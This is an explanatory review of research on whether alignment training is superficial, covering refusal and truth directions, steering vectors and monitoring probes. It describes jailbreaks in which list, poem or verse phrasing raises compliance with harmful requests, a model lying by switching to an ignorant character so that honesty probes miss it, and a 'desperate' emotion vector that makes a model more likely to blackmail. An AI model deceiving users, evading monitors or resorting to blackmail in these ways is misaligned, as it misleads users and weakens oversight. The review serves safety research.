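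*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compares models before and after alignment one token at a time. The aligned model first answers a question. At each position in that answer, the researchers give the base model the question and the preceding text, then check how highly it ranks the aligned model's next token. Both models rank the same token first at most positions. The exceptions are mainly discourse markers, transitional words and safety disclaimers, and they matter most early in the answer. *Nudging* (2024) reports that in the Llama-2, Gemma-2 and OLMo families, the predictions of base and aligned models differ mainly where the base model is uncertain.

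However, this method can make a large change in behaviour look small, because the base model is given the aligned model's earlier words. Suppose an aligned model refuses a harmful request with a 50-token reply that begins "I can't", while the base model would have begun with "Sure". Given "I can't", the base model is likely to continue the refusal, so only one or two of the 50 tokens count as changed, even though the two models would have given opposite answers. Classing safety disclaimers as stylistic also assumes part of the conclusion, since a disclaimer may contain the model's refusal.

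The effect of training also depends on its kind. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applies the same analysis to training for reasoning and mathematics. Reinforcement learning changed far fewer token choices than fine-tuning on examples did, and some of the changed words related to calculation, constraints and decisions.

In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), Yang, Li and Holtzman asked whether stylistic words could explain why aligned models give such similar replies each time. They measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens:

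B = exp(average entropy per token)

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, and the branching factor expresses this as an effective number of tokens. Twelve equally likely tokens give a branching factor of 12, while one token at 95% and another at 5% give about 1.2. In Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, alignment training made the branching factor two to five times smaller overall, and in some cases cut it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply.

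The team then generated text with the base version of Llama-3-70B, but had the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supply a single word whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the text, and the base model's branching factor fell. Yang and colleagues infer that words like "Sure" steer a base model toward a narrow range of continuations that it had already learned in pretraining.

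That explains the narrow range of outputs better than it explains their content, because two equally predictable replies can have opposite meanings. The inserted words also came from an aligned model that had been given the request, so an opening "Sure" may reflect that model's decision to help as well as its style.

### What a new output layer can recover

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. A model turns its final activation h into a score for every possible next token by multiplying it by a matrix W. The team froze the rest of a base model and trained only a correction to this matrix:

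scores = (W + ΔW)h

Training the correction brought the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the aligned model's on the same text. The attention heads and MLPs stayed the same, so the correction could change only how the model chose a token from what the earlier layers had computed.

The table shows results for Llama-2, including base models fine-tuned on the LIMA examples.

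| Model | Maths problems solved | Truthful and informative answers | Unsafe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| 7B, LIMA examples | 5.8% | 42% | 84% |
| 7B, new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| 7B, chat version | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| 13B, base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| 13B, LIMA examples | 11.4% | 51% | 82% |
| 13B, new output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
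| 13B, chat version | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

The new output layer recovered all of the improvement in safety, 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% of the improvement in mathematics. The LIMA examples made neither model safer, so learning an assistant's general manner wasn't enough to make these models refuse.

In one problem, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices without multiplying by the quantities. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and multiplied each price correctly, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The chat model got it right. Laying out the steps helped the base model, so a change of style can improve reasoning, but it didn't prevent the addition error. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap with the chat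 model to reasoning and the use of context.

The safety result doesn't show that refusal is only a style, because an output layer can use any information that is easy to read from the final activation. If the base model learned during pretraining to represent a request as harmful, the correction can turn that information into the words of a refusal. The correction might also make the model more likely to refuse a wide range of requests. The model still answered mathematics questions, but these tests didn't include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

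### Style levels off before reasoning does

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. They had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers of Llama-3 models by type of error. Errors of style and format levelled off after about 100 examples, while errors of reasoning kept falling. Accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

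P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, for instance, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as many examples.

They also found that preference tests like LIMA's can be misleading. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of comparisons. On questions that needed several steps of factual reasoning, however, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model.

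Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", based on tests of mathematics, coding, factual reasoning and instruction following. They didn't test refusal or deference, which could stop changing with further training as early as style does or as late as reasoning does.

Part of the dispute is over what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define it by the length of a program:

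C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model's weights θ

The program used to adapt a model to a task can contain training examples, extra weights or a prompt. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough to get strong results from pretrained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Getting the best results from a pretrained model could take megabytes or gigabytes, whereas a post-trained model needed a far shorter program to reach the same score. On this account, both sides are partly right, because pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach.

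A short program can control behavior other than style. For example, a steering vector of 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, whether it controls formality or refusal.

### Truth and refusal before and after post-training

Alignment changes few tokens, but it could still change a lot inside the model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* by comparing directions in base and post-trained models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

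The truth direction barely changed between the base and chat versions of Llama. A probe trained on the base model classified statements in the chat model about as well as the chat model's own probe did, ranging from 2.3 points worse to 3.8 points better across six datasets. The base model's truth direction could also switch the chat model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" as effectively as the chat model's own direction. This evidence covers simple factual statements. For sycophantic lying, however, Ying and colleagues found that post-training did change how well truth probes transferred.

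The refusal direction changed much more. Du and colleagues removed directions while Llama models responded to harmful requests, and added them when the requests were harmless. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model and test | No steering | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples, direction removed | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Fine-tuned on examples, direction added | 1% | 100% | 85% |
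| Chat version, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Chat version, direction added | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the chat model, but it could still make the model fine-tuned on examples refuse, so the contrast with truth is weaker in the fine-tuned model. We can't attribute the difference between the two models to later stages of training, because another team built the fine-tuned model with its own data.

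The base model also refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its "refusal" direction may represent harm or subject matter more than refusal. This would explain why removing it had so little effect.

Reblitz-Richardson followed the same process in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. The base model's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.155 with the final one. The 95th percentile for unrelated directions in a matched comparison was 0.070, so the base model had a weak precursor of the final direction. This precursor stabilized over the last part of pretraining but didn't grow into the final direction, and its cosine with that direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Both directions were nearly the same when estimated from different halves of the data, so noise can't explain the low cosine.

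The directions that represent moral content, by contrast, were already stable by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning on examples then rotated them by about 40 degrees (a cosine of 0.757 with their earlier position), and further training left them there. So in OLMo-3, post-training adjusted what the model had learned about morality during pretraining, but created most of the refusal direction.

Low cosine similarities alone would be weak evidence for this, but steering with the base direction in Llama also failed to reproduce the chat direction's effect, which strengthens the case.

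The training method also affects how a model represents refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse in three ways: by imitating examples, by imitating examples that include reasoning about safety, and by learning to prefer one reply over another. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. Training with reasoning produced the most distinct direction in all three models. The preference method used a different set of prompts, so differences between the two kinds of imitation are easier to attribute to the training method.

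The methods also produced different behaviour. After plain imitation, Llama complied with 34.3% of one set of harmful requests and refused 59.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. With reasoning, it complied with 6.7% and refused 42.8%. If post-training only selected a way of refusing that the model already had, we would expect the methods to produce more similar results.

### Whether answers follow what a model represents

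A model can have a stable truth direction and still give untruthful answers. In *Represented but misread* (2026), Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on statements with and without negation. Probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models gave answers that didn't reflect this distinction, which post-training corrected.

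Laubrock looked for where the repair took place by joining the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other, and separately by copying activations between versions. The weights responsible were in the middle layers. From about halfway through the network, the repair was present in the activations at tokens after the statement, such as the question's. In earlier layers, the activations for the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested. The change was therefore mostly in how the models used the information, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would suggest, but it wasn't limited to the last steps before the output.

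Post-training can also make answers worse. Laubrock asked the models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes distinguished human from AI texts well, but the models' answers did not, and on average post-training made the answers less sensitive to the difference.

In a further experiment, adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the answers for newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them for chat messages. The information readable from the texts changed little. This small dataset changed a judgment unrelated to the model's style, which is another reason not to infer from LIMA's 1,000 examples that alignment training teaches only a style.

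### When refusal depends on the style of a request

Training a model on a style can also change its values by accident. Training models to be warm made them more likely to accept false beliefs, and training them on a format can make them refuse less.

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) removed phrases such as "create a list of" from 2,134 harmful requests, leaving only the harmful subject. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often when the phrase was present. Removing the phrase changes more than style because it turns a request into a bare topic, but the team found the same effect in a separate test where they added style phrases. Rewording a harmful request in verse can also make a model less likely to refuse it.

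Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless requests for lists or for poems. The model then complied with more harmful requests overall, and the increase was largest when those requests asked for the same style as the training data. Training on varied styles raised compliance least. The model had probably learned to treat a familiar kind of request as harmless. If so, style affects whether the model refuses, but style and refusal need not share a direction inside the model.

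The proposed defence, SafeStyle, adds 50 examples of safe replies to harmful requests, written in the same style as the rest of the fine-tuning data. The table shows how many percentage points compliance with harmful requests changed after fine-tuning on 10,000 requests in one style.

| Model | Style | No safety examples | Safety examples in varied styles | Safety examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
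| Qwen2.5-3B | Poem | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Legal document | +70.5 | +44.5 | −6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Poem | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Legal document | +43.7 | +5.8 | −4.7 |

An alternative to SafeStyle limits how far fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of a reply. It kept the rise in compliance for poems below one point in all three models, which fits the finding that alignment matters most at the start of an answer. But for Shakespearean English, Gemma's compliance rose by 26.7 points with this defence, while SafeStyle reduced it by 10.5 points. With SafeStyle, Llama also learned to write poems about as well as it did with no safety examples, so it could take on the style without losing its refusals.

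## What a similarity or a difference would imply

Suppose researchers found that honesty and formality were each represented by one direction, in the same layers, and that steering worked equally well on both. The two traits would share a format but could still differ in role, meaning what sets each trait and what later layers use it for. An earlier estimate of harm can set the refusal direction, which then affects whether the model helps at all. The register of the user's message might set a formality direction, which affects only word choice. A developer who knows a trait's format knows how to adjust it, but needs to know its role to predict when the trait will fail.

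Gupta and colleagues draw a related distinction between showing that a behaviour occurs, showing that it has consequences, and showing what causes it inside the model. The claim that honesty is encoded like formality is about causes, so supporting it requires interventions that could have shown it to be false.

### Why a steering vector isn't unique

Very different vectors can have much the same effect, as they did for authors' styles and for refusal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. For a small push along v,

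change in output scores ≈ αJv

The Jacobian, J, is a table of how much each output score changes when each number in the activation changes. If a vector n has no effect on the output (Jn = 0), then v + n has the same steering effect as v.

Suppose an output score is the sum of the first and third numbers in an activation. Adding either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1) to the activation raises the score by 1, although the two vectors are perpendicular. Adding their difference, (1, 0, −1), leaves the score unchanged. Someone who saw only the output couldn't tell which of the two numbers the model normally uses.

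In a real model, J varies with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another. The proof also holds only for small pushes. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore tested the idea on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait, they compared the difference in means with the direction along which the same activations varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores of texts steered with one or the other differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Truthfulness and formality both fitted this pattern.

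The tests are less convincing than the argument, because two vectors that both did very little would also look equivalent. In one set of tests, adding a random perpendicular vector changed the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers. Adding such a vector with the same length as v also moved the raw output scores about as far as v did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. The results support the claim that behaviour alone can't identify the direction a model uses, but not the claim that most directions have no effect.

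Conversely, one vector can affect similar prompts differently. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that the outcome depends partly on components perpendicular to the difference between examples with and without the concept.

Taking a difference in means always gives some direction, and many directions can work, so finding one for honesty and one for formality is little evidence that a model represents them in the same way.

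### What a fair comparison needs

A better design would have a model answer many questions like the herbal tea one in four ways: honestly and formally, honestly and casually, falsely and formally, and falsely and casually. The difference in means between honest and false replies would then give an honesty direction, and regrouping the same replies by tone would give a formality direction. The honest and false replies would cover the same questions in the same mix of tones, so differences in topic or tone wouldn't affect the honesty direction. The researchers would have to use facts the model knows, or some of the false replies would be mistakes.

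Researchers should also compare the traits across the same layers. Kang and colleagues found that vectors for different languages were similar in early layers and diverged in later ones, so a comparison at a single layer can mislead. Every test needs random vectors of the same length as controls, and preferably vectors built from shuffled labels.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) used a design fairly close to this one in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They tested sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with one procedure and a random control. For all four, a small part of the steering vector caused much of its erratic behaviour, so unreliable steering is not limited to values. However, sentiment is only partly a matter of style. Their analysis also defined each behaviour by the first word of the reply, such as "Great" for positive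 sentiment or "I" for refusal, which favours whatever is visible in the wording.

Visibility is the hardest property to match, because honesty often can't be seen in the wording of a text, as formality can. If a probe detects formality more easily than honesty, that may be because formality is already present in the tokens. Researchers could compare honesty with a subtle style, such as slight irony, and refusal with an obvious one. They could also match traits on the signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai used to predict steerability.

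### Monitoring

If honesty were a direction, a developer could monitor it with one dot product per token, which takes very little computation. A single readout would cover several kinds of failure only if they shared a component, such as departure from the assistant character. That component seems to exist, but a developer can't tell from distance to the assistant alone whether the new character is harmless or harmful. Developers will probably need a readout for each kind of failure, and even one is hard to build, since some deception probes also react to role-play.

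Marks and colleagues are more optimistic because they expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits, such as ambition or resentment, which a model represents in itself much as it does in people described in its training data. Auditors would then know what to look for. Anthropic already uses probes for a chosen set of traits, including deception, before it releases a model. But Marks and colleagues accept that traits carried over from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, which would make them seem more common than they are.

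They also describe a kind of deception that an honesty probe might miss. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened, so no character is lying, but the user is still misled. To catch this, a monitor would have to track which character the model is playing.

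How active a direction is can depend on the character the model is playing. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, cite work on a direction for how much a model likes a task. With the default assistant, it was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. With an evil character, it was strongly active for phishing. They cite a similar result for truth. Von Klinski and colleagues, however, could still read the ordinary assistant's view while Llama 3.3 70B argued that the Earth is flat. Both results can hold if only some directions depend on the character.

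If a value depends on an earlier judgment, developers should monitor that judgment too. A low reading for refusal is normal on a harmless request. If the reading for harm is high, though, a low reading for refusal would suggest that the model has detected the harm and is helping anyway.

### An audit of preventative steering

Fine-tuning can change a model's tone by accident, and if values are represented in the same way, they might shift just as easily. Beckmann and Butlin point out that fine-tuning can teach a model to add a constant vector to its residual stream. If that vector points along a trait's direction, the model behaves as though someone were steering it. A test case is preventative steering, in which developers add the trait's persona vector during fine-tuning, so that training shifts the model less in that direction, and then remove the vector. In a simplified example, fitting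 the data requires a shift of 5 along the direction and the developers supply 3. The model learns the other 2, and only that shift remains once the developers remove their vector.

Earlier tests had checked that the technique preserves a model's abilities, but not that it preserves refusal. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that taught either hallucination or sycophancy, while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows how often harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark succeeded, and how much of the trait remained at strength 3.

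| Model | Trait | Attack success, strength 0 | Attack success, strength 3 | Trait score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

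Scores on a general knowledge test varied by at most 2.1 points within each series of strengths, and the replies stayed coherent, so the usual checks would have missed these changes. The hallucination vector made attacks much less successful in all three models. Most of this drop came at strengths of 1.25 or less, where the hallucination score was still above 96%. The vector therefore affected refusal more than hallucination, the trait it was meant to prevent.

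The exception is Llama with the sycophancy vector, where attack success rose, but by only 3.7 points in a single run. On another benchmark, XSTest, Llama's compliance with unsafe requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. The benchmarks also gave different results for Qwen2.5-14B. Its HarmBench result didn't change, but its compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors are partly entangled with refusal. The training data also matter. Even without steering, attacks succeeded far more often after training on hallucination than after training on sycophancy. The hallucination data probably weakened refusal, and the vector may have prevented some of this weakening. Hallucination and refusal may be linked because inventing an answer and complying with a harmful request both involve answering when the model should decline. Itai and colleagues found such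 a link in Qwen3-4B, where changing the missing-knowledge direction also affected refusals of harmful requests.

The audit had no random vector as a control, and any added vector might interfere with what the model learns in training. It also had no style vector, so we can't use it to judge whether refusal shifts more easily than tone. Some values may shift more easily than others. Post-training barely changed Llama's truth direction but changed its refusal direction considerably, so training may alter when a model refuses while leaving its grasp of what is true largely intact.

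### Teaching and personalising a manner

If a manner and a value share a component, training on one will also teach some of the other. Marks and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants an assistant to keep its instructions private. The developer could train it to say either that it doesn't know its instructions or that it can't reveal them. Both replies keep the secret and can be polite, but the first is false. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the false reply would make the assistant more willing to lie in general.

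A model's values could also determine how it writes. *LLMs roleplay characters* argues that developers asked for an assistant that was cheerful, helpful, truthful and never embarrassing to the company, and left the model to infer what kind of person behaves like that. The resulting character always talks in a "customer service voice".

An app that lets users choose a tone could therefore change more than the tone, unless styles and values are fully separate. The evidence suggests that the risk depends on the style. Warmth training made models more deferential and a conciseness vector weakened refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, while training models to be cold did little harm to their accuracy. A developer would have to test each tone separately, including with users who hold false beliefs and users who try to get past refusals. For tones taught by fine-tuning, adding refusals written in the same tone,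 as SafeStyle does, could limit the damage.

### Judging values from text

Most of these tests rely on another model to judge the replies. That would be enough if a value such as honesty were only a style, but a lie can have the same tone as an honest answer. Judges can also mistake style for a value, as when they rated more receptive versions of Reddit comments as more sycophantic although the comments' verdicts hardly changed.

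Agreement with human raters doesn't rule this out, because people may respond to the same wording. The DeceptionBench benchmark has a reported 97.1% agreement with humans, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to tell whether a reply was deceptive.

Wording may also explain some of the disagreement in the preventative steering audit. The XSTest labels record whether a reply refuses, while the HarmBench classifier detects harmful behaviour. A reply that agrees to help but contains nothing useful could count as unsafe on XSTest and safe on HarmBench. The benchmarks also use different requests, so wording is only a possible explanation.

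The four versions of the herbal tea answer would make a good test for a judge. The judge should give the formal and casual honest answers the same honesty score, and give both false answers lower scores. A judge with the relevant medical knowledge could do this. To distinguish a lie from a mistake, it would also need evidence of what the model represents as true, which a single reply can't provide.

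### Whose values are they?

If anyone can turn a model's honesty up or down the way they can its formality, the honesty may seem like a performance. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* raises this concern about alignment techniques in general.

Marks and colleagues hold that the values belong to the Assistant, a character, rather than to the network that simulates it. A character consists of such traits, so honesty is still the Assistant's own when the network encodes it like any other trait. Their best argument is that a model uses the same internal features for the Assistant as for people in its training text, and that outside a chat it often reverts to predicting text. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the chat template, it continued the request as if it were part of a programming notebook file.

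They are unsure how complete this account is. On one view, which they call the shoggoth view after a fictional monster, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character but has no goals of its own. In one experiment, they wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it liked if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails. They had the model continue the message from just before the result. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the model before post-training usually gave about even odds. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected what the model wrote in the user's message. This could mean that the network shares those preferences, or that the character's traits carry over into other text.

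Beckmann and Butlin treat personas, stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits that can recur across conversations, as serious candidates for being minds. They argue that directions help make a persona identifiable, because a single direction can shape behaviour in almost every context. On this view, finding that honesty is a direction is a reason to attribute honesty to a persona. They also allow that the mind may instead be the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever persona it adopts.

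*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues against separate minds for characters, using the example of two people playing a role-playing game. We could explain the game with four minds, one for each player and one for each character, but the players' minds are enough because the characters' thoughts depend on the players'. By analogy, the Assistant's honesty would belong to the model. The main weakness of the analogy is that the players clearly have minds apart from their roles, and a language model may not.

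*ANIMASK* (2026) offers some evidence that a model contributes values of its own. It replays stories in which models play the characters, removes the character description at each decision, and compares the choices made with and without it. When the choices differ, the model is more cautious without the description. But a chat model without a description is probably still playing the Assistant, so the caution may come from that character.

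Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, is sceptical of inferring a mental state from a direction. Researchers at Anthropic found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and strengthening the one for "desperate" made the model more likely to resort to blackmail. But the model used the same directions for the emotions of users and fictional characters. Williams argues that existing tests don't adequately distinguish having a pleasant or unpleasant state from attributing it to someone else or playing a role. The argument extends to values, since an honesty direction could be active because the model is being honest or because it is portraying someone who is.

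*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account for current models but expects it to fail for a superintelligent AI. Pretraining text contains no real examples of such an AI, so a model that reached that level through heavy reinforcement learning would have to extrapolate its character's values and might do so very differently from how a person would. A commenter replies that abilities grow gradually, so traits reinforced along the way would probably persist.

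None of these positions depends on whether a value has a direction. A more useful test is how much the value affects text other than the character's own words, and refusal may differ from tone in this respect. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document on making anthrax, with no chat template, it always changed the subject. Claude Opus 4.6 showed none of the Assistant's manner when it continued the notebook. These are isolated examples from two models, but researchers could test both traits on the same texts. If refusal persisted where the Assistant's tone disappeared, the two would have different roles even if each were a single direction.
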